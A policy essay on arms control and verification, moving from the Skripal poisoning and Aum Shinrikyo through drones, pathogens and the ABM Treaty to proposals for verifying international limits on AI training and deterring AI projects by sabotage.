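In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone put a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He, his daughter and a police officer survived, but in July 2018 a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. The treaty's inspections had given no warning, which isn't surprising for such a small quantity.

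Britain blamed Russia within days, and Russia denied it. By the end of March, more than twenty countries had expelled about 150 Russian officials between them. The OPCW did not report until April. Its laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the organisation had no power at the time to decide who had used it. British investigators later identified the suspects as Russian military intelligence officers.

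The allies responded quickly because they trusted British intelligence, so the treaty's investigators played little part in the speed of the response. A country with fewer allies and without such a good intelligence service would have needed the OPCW much more. The treaty also gave other governments a reason to concern themselves with an attempted murder in one English city. In 2019 its members added Novichok agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls.

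The punishment probably did not deter Russia. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found a nerve agent of the same family. Poisoning a Russian in Russia carries less risk of foreign retaliation, so the expulsions may still have helped deter attacks abroad, but this is hard to know.

### Private groups and Resolution 1540

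Treaties apply to private groups only through national laws. The CWC requires each member to pass such laws, as the OPCW's *Article I* summarises. In 2004 the Security Council extended a similar duty to every country through Resolution 1540, which forbids states to help private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime for such groups to make or own these weapons, and must control the relevant materials, including exports. A committee reviews what governments do, and its mandate runs until November 2032, according to a paper submitted to the BWC Working Group. The committee has no inspectors and depends largely on governments' own reports.

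In June 1994 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto. Later that year the police found chemical traces of sarin near its compound, but they were slow to act, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religious organisation and partly because Japan had no specific law against making sarin. Parliament passed one in April 1995, a month after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway.

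The CWC had been agreed at the time but didn't come into force until 1997. If the convention and the national laws implementing it had been in place, the traces could have given the police a clear reason to search the compound months earlier. Resolution 1540 would also have required controls on the cult's suppliers, though the cult bought through companies that looked legitimate. OPCW inspectors would probably have made no difference, because the cult would never have declared its plant.

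Japan outlawed biological weapons in 1982, when it joined the BWC, but the cult still spent years trying to make them without the police noticing. Such a law helps only if someone is looking for violations. A law against chemical weapons probably would have helped most in late 1994, when the police already had evidence but no crime to charge.

In Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane also distinguish between private groups and states. They would stop private groups by limiting their access to materials and skills, and influence states through transparency, attribution and accountability. If AI replaces some of those skills, controls on materials will matter more.

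### Drones, pathogens and replicators

The five protections carry over unevenly to the newer weapons.

| Protection | Autonomous drones | Engineered pathogens | Replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer weapons | Little, because new software can convert piloted drones | Some, mainly by ending large state programmes | Good, if nobody builds the first one |
| Warning | Little, except from tests of large swarms | Some, mostly from defectors and suppliers' records | Good only if the work needs a large, unusual plant |
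| Investigation | Some, but wreckage seldom shows what chose the target | Some, but it may take years | Little, if they spread within days |
| Help | Good, if others have interceptors to spare | Good, if others aren't fighting the same epidemic | None until someone can build defensive machines |
| Joint punishment | Some, against states not already at war | Some, if investigators can name a state | Little once they are loose |

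Drones already fall under the CWC when they carry banned chemicals. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's executive council in March that Russian drones drop riot control agents to drive soldiers out of their shelters. Laboratories used by the OPCW have confirmed such agents in samples from Ukraine, but this doesn't by itself prove who used them. The work is also slow for a war, with the OPCW (2025) reporting in June 2025 on samples from an incident that February. The European Union has imposed sanctions on Russian units linked to chemical weapons, but the attacks have continued, and Ukraine has counted more than 13,300 since 2022 (Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Reports Over 13,300 Russian Chemical Attacks Since 2022*).

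Security Council Resolution 1540 doesn't require countries to keep drones that carry only explosives away from terrorists, because it covers only unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could extend it, but civilian drones would be much harder to control than sarin.

No arms control treaty obliges anyone to help a country defend itself against drones either, although Ukraine counted about 55,000 Russian attack drones in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a version of Article X, with interceptors, sensors and training instead of gas masks. Governments might hesitate to sign it because interceptors, unlike gas masks, would also work against weapons that the treaty allows. Sending interceptors would also look like joining the war. Countries that want this kind of help will probably have to get it from allies.

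Help is worth most against a contagious disease. Other countries have a selfish reason to send it, because stopping the outbreak abroad protects their own people, so a promise to help is more believable than a promise to fight. But they may keep supplies for themselves, as rich countries did with vaccines during COVID-19. A commitment to share a fixed part of existing stocks in the first weeks, before most countries had any cases, would be easier to keep than a general duty to help. It would be better still if it took effect without the Security Council, perhaps by a majority vote like the OPCW's.

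Nearly all protection against replicators would have to be in place before anyone released them. If they doubled every day, they would multiply 64-fold during a six-day procedure like Article X's, and no country has defensive machines to send. Governments would have more time against slow replicators, such as those that Freitas expected heat to hold back for months, but the extra time would help only if somebody had already built a defence and agreed to share it.

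## Combining defences with verified limits

A country that keeps its defences after signing a treaty has some protection if the treaty fails. But defences can alarm a rival, as missile shields did in the Cold War, and the rival may then reject the treaty or build more weapons. A government that wants both defences and treaties therefore needs to know which defences do not threaten its rivals.

### Jervis's four cases

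In his 1978 article, Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. The answers produce four cases. Jervis wrote about armies and nuclear missiles, so the table extends his argument to newer defences.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states have reason to arm and strike first (active shields, secret vaccine programmes) | States alarm one another but can usually all be fairly safe (interceptor drones against Shaheds) |
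| Easy to tell apart | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but an aggressor may still win (nets in a city, public vaccine stocks against a new disease) | Safest (shelters at an airfield, masks and clean air in place before an outbreak) |

Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case, largely because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. They believed attack had the advantage, so each side hurried to move first. The war soon showed that machine guns and trenches made defence much stronger. Governments that expect drones to favour the attacker could make the same mistake, even if interceptors turn out to work well.

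Jervis considers a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. A net over a road qualifies, but interceptor drones are harder to classify. Most have a short range, but so did the anti-aircraft missiles that covered Egypt's troops when they attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis thought that attack would have been impossible without the missiles. Interceptors could protect an invading army in the same way, and the factory that makes them could switch to making attack drones. A neighbour has less to fear from interceptors at fixed sites around power stations than from the same number on trucks near the border.

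A state cannot invade another with masks or vaccines, but a secret vaccine can still worry a rival, because a state that had vaccinated its own people could release the disease with less fear that it would spread back to them. The vaccine's owner could ease this worry by announcing the vaccine and sharing doses.

Active shields do worst on both of Jervis's questions. They would operate inside other countries' territory, and Drexler expected dangerous replicators to arrive before a shield that could stop them.

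Even a harmless defence reveals little about its owner's intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, all states tend to choose defensive forces, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to prove its motives. A neighbour's anti-drone nets don't show whether it also has ten thousand attack drones in a warehouse. To find out, other states need a verifiable limit on attack drones.

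### The ABM Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the hardest case for combining defences with arms control, because it deliberately limited defences. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned interceptors at sea, in the air and in space. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

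Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds 200 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a warhead. If the other side attacks first with all its warheads, the interceptors stop about 100 and 900 arrive. But if the side with interceptors strikes first and destroys 90 percent of its rival's warheads, it can fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 100, and only about 25 arrive. The interceptors therefore protect their owner much better when it attacks first. To land 100 warheads after a surprise attack, as it could before the interceptors were built, the rival would need about 2,000 warheads instead of 1,000.

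Supporters of the treaty wanted to prevent this kind of race. They also thought the limits would be fairly easy to verify, because a nationwide shield needed huge radars that took years to build.

Critics of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty objected that it deliberately left people without protection. President Reagan asked in 1983 whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. The treaty also left both countries exposed to an accidental launch. It did not stop the offensive race, and both sides added thousands of warheads over the next fifteen years. The Soviet Union also broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border areas where such radars were allowed. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The case shows that satellites could catch such a violation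 before the radar was working.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and against hostile states that had a few missiles. Opponents replied that terrorists were more likely to smuggle a bomb than to launch a missile, that the interceptors were unproven, and that Russia and China would respond with more weapons. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

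At first, events seemed to support Bush. The United States and Russia agreed to cut warheads further in 2002 and 2010. But Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the day after the withdrawal took effect. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American decision for them. China had more to fear from a small shield than Russia did, because only about twenty Chinese missiles could reach most of the United States in 2002. China has since built many more, though it may have wanted a larger arsenal anyway.

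The ABM problem arises when a defence would stop a weapon that a rival depends on for its security. No government openly relies on pathogens to deter its enemies, so none can reasonably complain that better masks weaken its deterrent. But a small state may rely on drones to deter a larger neighbour, and it would be less safe if that neighbour protected its cities with interceptors and kept its bombers. An agreement could address this by requiring states that add interceptors to cut their long-range attack weapons.

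### Drexler's plan for defences at scale

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler proposes an arrangement of this kind on a far larger scale. He argues that AI will let people design and deploy complex systems very quickly, and that rivals could use this ability to build overwhelming defences together. He thinks asking whether a technology favours defence is misleading, because the question assumes that both sides deploy similar amounts of attack and defence, when under an agreement they could build far more defences than weapons.

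A verified limit on small drones can make defending against them affordable, and that defence in turn makes a small violation less dangerous. At the prices and success rate given earlier, shooting down a $500 drone costs $3,300 to $6,700, so a defender loses a spending race. If a verified limit held the rival to 10,000 drones, interceptors to stop them all would cost $33 million to $67 million, which most states could afford. Stopping ten million drones would cost $33 billion to $67 billion. This assumes that the interceptors are in the right places and that inspectors can count the drones, which would be difficult.

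In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposes addressing the counting problem with structured transparency, which means revealing only what the parties have agreed to reveal. It would be built from tools that remove secret details and limit which questions an inspector may ask and how often. For example, a program inside a drone factory could examine every production record but report only whether output was within the limit. The sensor at the missile plant under the INF Treaty worked on the same principle. *Defense-favoured coordination* likewise suggests that secure AI systems could act as go-betweens for information too sensitive to share directly.

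*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), also by Drexler, argues that the steps have to come in a certain order. Provably secure software would come first, because structured transparency depends on it. Much greater manufacturing capacity would follow, then the ability to deploy new systems quickly, and finally the mass deployment of defences. Drexler expects AI to speed up all these steps without changing their order.

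He doesn't ask governments to stop competing now. In his scenario, specialists on both sides prepare plans while the race continues. As AI advances, governments become less sure that they can win, and eventually they adopt the plans and convert their arms industries to defence, which he calls a late pivot.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler illustrates the incentives with rough numbers. If both sides choose mutual defence, each gains 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, each may gain or lose 100. A government would have to be at least 97.5 percent sure of winning to prefer a race for dominance to mutual defence.

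Drexler's plan needs verification because, on the same figures, a government that trusts its rival to cooperate can still gain 100 instead of 95 by secretly seeking dominance. If getting caught meant returning to an even race, worth zero on average, a 5 percent chance of detection would be enough to remove the temptation. But Drexler concedes that his figures may undervalue aims such as recovering sacred territory. If a government valued mutual defence at only 50, the chance of detection would have to be 50 percent.

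### Who goes first, and who checks

The transition to defences may be more dangerous than either the race before it or the result. If one side finished its defences three months early, it could use that time to threaten a rival that couldn't threaten it back. Building in stages would reduce this danger. If each side built a tenth of its defences at a time and waited for inspectors to confirm that the other had done the same, neither would ever be more than a tenth ahead. Each inspection would take time, however, and a late pivot would leave little of it.

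A government that believes it is winning may also see no reason to change course. Drexler recognises that such confidence would be dangerous, because a losing nuclear power might attack before its rival's lead became decisive. His plan works best while neither side knows who is ahead, but uncertain governments tend to keep secret weapons in reserve.

The danger from a secret reserve depends on the weapon. If a country's defences could stop 10,000 drones, a hidden stock of 500 would add little to the threat. A hidden pathogen is more dangerous because an attacker can grow as much as they need from a small sample. Defences against disease would therefore have to work against any pathogen the rival had kept, which favours clean air and masks over vaccines for particular diseases.

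Both sides also have to trust the inspecting software. A program written by one side might contain a back door that leaks the other side's secrets, or a flaw that hides violations. Drexler suggests that trust can start out imperfect and grow as several AI systems with different biases check one another. If three programs each missed a fifth of violations, and their errors were independent, fewer than one in a hundred violations would get past all three. Programs trained on similar data would probably miss some of the same violations, so the real figure would be higher.

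A mathematical proof that a program is secure would help, but it covers only what the programmers thought to specify. It doesn't show that the chip running the program is genuine, that the factory's records are true, or that a drone's software will be the same tomorrow.

Drexler proposes that a government which sees the benefits of mutual defence should press a reluctant rival to accept it, preferably by warning of the dangers of an arms race rather than threatening punishment. If the rival understood the offer and still refused, he would take this as a possible sign of hostile intent. That inference is risky, since the rival may refuse because it distrusts the software or fears a trick. American officials drew a similar inference when Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors, and they were wrong about his weapons.

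### How governments could monitor AI development

Governments could also limit the AI that helps people develop new weapons. In theory, one such agreement would cover all three threats. AI training would be easier to monitor than laboratories because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in large data centres.

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of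 the server. However, a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer for it.

Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. The operator declares its work, and inspectors repeat samples of it on computers that both sides trust. If they confirm 7 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 are far too few for a forbidden training run of 5 million chip-hours. But 25 such centres working together would have enough unexplained time for one, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the whole country.

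Another method is to restrict how much data can move between groups of chips. A group could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires moving little data, but it could not efficiently help distant groups train a large model. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to see any code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. In practice the layers would not be fully independent. For example, a government that could frighten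 its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them soon. The technical layers need much more work, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until that work is done. Inspectors also need to discover a forbidden training run before someone copies the finished model.

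### What limits on AI would miss

An agreement on large data centres would do very little about drones. The software that guides a drone over the last few hundred metres runs on small commercial chips, and armies already have this software. Tracking every processor that could fly a drone would require monitoring much of the electronics industry.

Verified limits on AI training would help only partly with pathogens. The general AI models that advise people on laboratory work need large data centres to train them, but some specialised biological models are small enough to train on a few chips. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not cover the small models.

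Open-weight models are another gap, because anyone can download and run them. The best ones trail the leading closed models by months. If a company withholds a dangerous ability from the public, an open model may soon have a similar one, and nobody can recall the copies. Limits on the most advanced training would still give defenders some time. A few months might be enough to update DNA screening software, but not to refit a country's buildings with air filters.

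The limits would also weaken as AI developers became more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that takes 8,000 chips now would take 1,000 in three years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, and it would then cover many more data centres and much more ordinary business activity.

Limits on AI may be most useful against replicators, because the main reason to expect replicators soon is that very advanced AI might speed up the science behind them. Even then, a treaty limiting AI would only delay the danger, and governments would have to use that time to agree on rules for the replicators themselves.

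Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues for defensive AI and describes AI as "less like uranium and more like malware". The comparison fits software that anyone can copy, but it fits AI chips poorly because they are physical goods made in a few factories, so governments can track them somewhat as they track uranium.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose enforcing limits on AI by threatening sabotage. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A state might disarm its rivals if it alone controlled superintelligence, or endanger everyone if it lost control of it. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building it. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold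 War's mutual assured destruction.

Rivals would begin by spying and could then secretly interfere with a model's training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities. Drawing on the ABM Treaty, they also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, so that everyone's projects remain vulnerable.

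Proponents of deterrence by sabotage also see a role for inspections. The threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to let inspectors confirm that its data centre was running only ordinary services. An AI inspector could examine secret code on site and report only whether the centre was following the rules.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the plan against its critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues had objected that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue. The threat works mainly as deterrence by denial, which means it deters a state by making its project likely to fail. A government that valued superintelligence at 1,000 and faced a project cost of 10 would try even with a 2 percent chance of success, so sabotage would have to be nearly certain to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer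 that even an undeterred state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

David Abecassis doubted that rivals could react in time if AI's self-improvement took only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would more likely take months or years. They propose treating fully autonomous AI research as the point at which sabotage is justified. This point may be hard to recognise, because AI already does some of the work in AI research and its share could grow gradually. They reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line and that governments can clarify their limits through regular talks.

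Rehman and colleagues also warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their plan. That is partly true, but their plan could also make an early attack more tempting, because it encourages governments to prepare attacks on data centres and to leave their own exposed. Their case is strongest when the threat of attack helps to bring in inspectors, who could show that a suspected project was harmless.

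The threat might delay a state's most advanced AI, but it would not stop an army that already has autonomous drones or a group with a small biological model. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on other measures against terrorists, especially chip controls and better security for AI models.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreements of this kind. They argue that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They also argue that China, which is behind in AI models and chips, would gain from any delay that bound only the United States. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

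They also consider verification almost impossible. The same AI model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. They would instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to such chips, while the United States and its allies moved ahead as fast as possible.

A treaty can bind two parties with the same words without binding them equally in practice. Dual use is also a problem for any treaty on how people use a model, but it is less of a problem for a treaty on large training projects, which need chips and electricity that inspectors can measure.

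Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has a similar enforcement problem. They cite smuggled chips and Chinese customers' use of American cloud services as evidence that a treaty would fail, but both also weaken the export controls they recommend. They could reply that imperfect export controls still slow China, whereas an imperfect treaty slows the side that obeys it. That is a serious argument for keeping strict controls until inspections work, but not for refusing to develop inspections.

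In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the benefits of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the best people at every intellectual task, as fast as possible. They argue that a race would leave less time for safety and could lead a frightened rival to start a war, so even the likely winner might be worse off. If one country races, its rivals also become more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

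Whether rivals would accept limits on AI and keep to them depends partly on how decisive a lead would be. If being first by a few months brought permanent dominance, the leader would have little reason to accept limits, and its rival would have a strong reason to cheat. If others could soon catch up, both would have more to gain from an agreement.

### When better verification makes agreement harder

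*Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay by Daley (2026), raises a subtler objection. Daley supposes that the United States and China agree to declare every large AI training project in advance. Inspectors would need records of how the chips are used, but those records may also reveal how quickly a country could expand its computing in a crisis. Better AI analysis would find both more violations and more secrets in the same records. The inspected country would then hand over less, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the inspecting country could use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which the inspected country would fear even more.

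Daley draws on the 1963 talks about banning nuclear tests. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable. The talks failed to produce a ban that covered underground tests, and the treaty that followed left them out.

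Daley doesn't conclude that verification is hopeless. He wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what inspectors have taken. He also wants rivals to test the methods together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear-test verification over two decades, but Daley warns that there won't be that much time for AI.

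The cycle Daley describes is a risk, but good design can sometimes avoid it, as the sensor at the INF missile plant did. AI monitoring may avoid it too, but that will depend on whether it improves the detection of cheating faster than it exposes secrets.

Defences could also help to break the cycle, because they reduce how certain a country needs to be that its rival is complying. A country with good interceptors can tolerate some doubt about a few hundred hidden drones, so it can accept less intrusive inspections, which its rival is more likely to allow. This reasoning is weaker for pathogens, since one hidden laboratory could be enough for an attack, and no country yet has defences good enough to make that risk tolerable.
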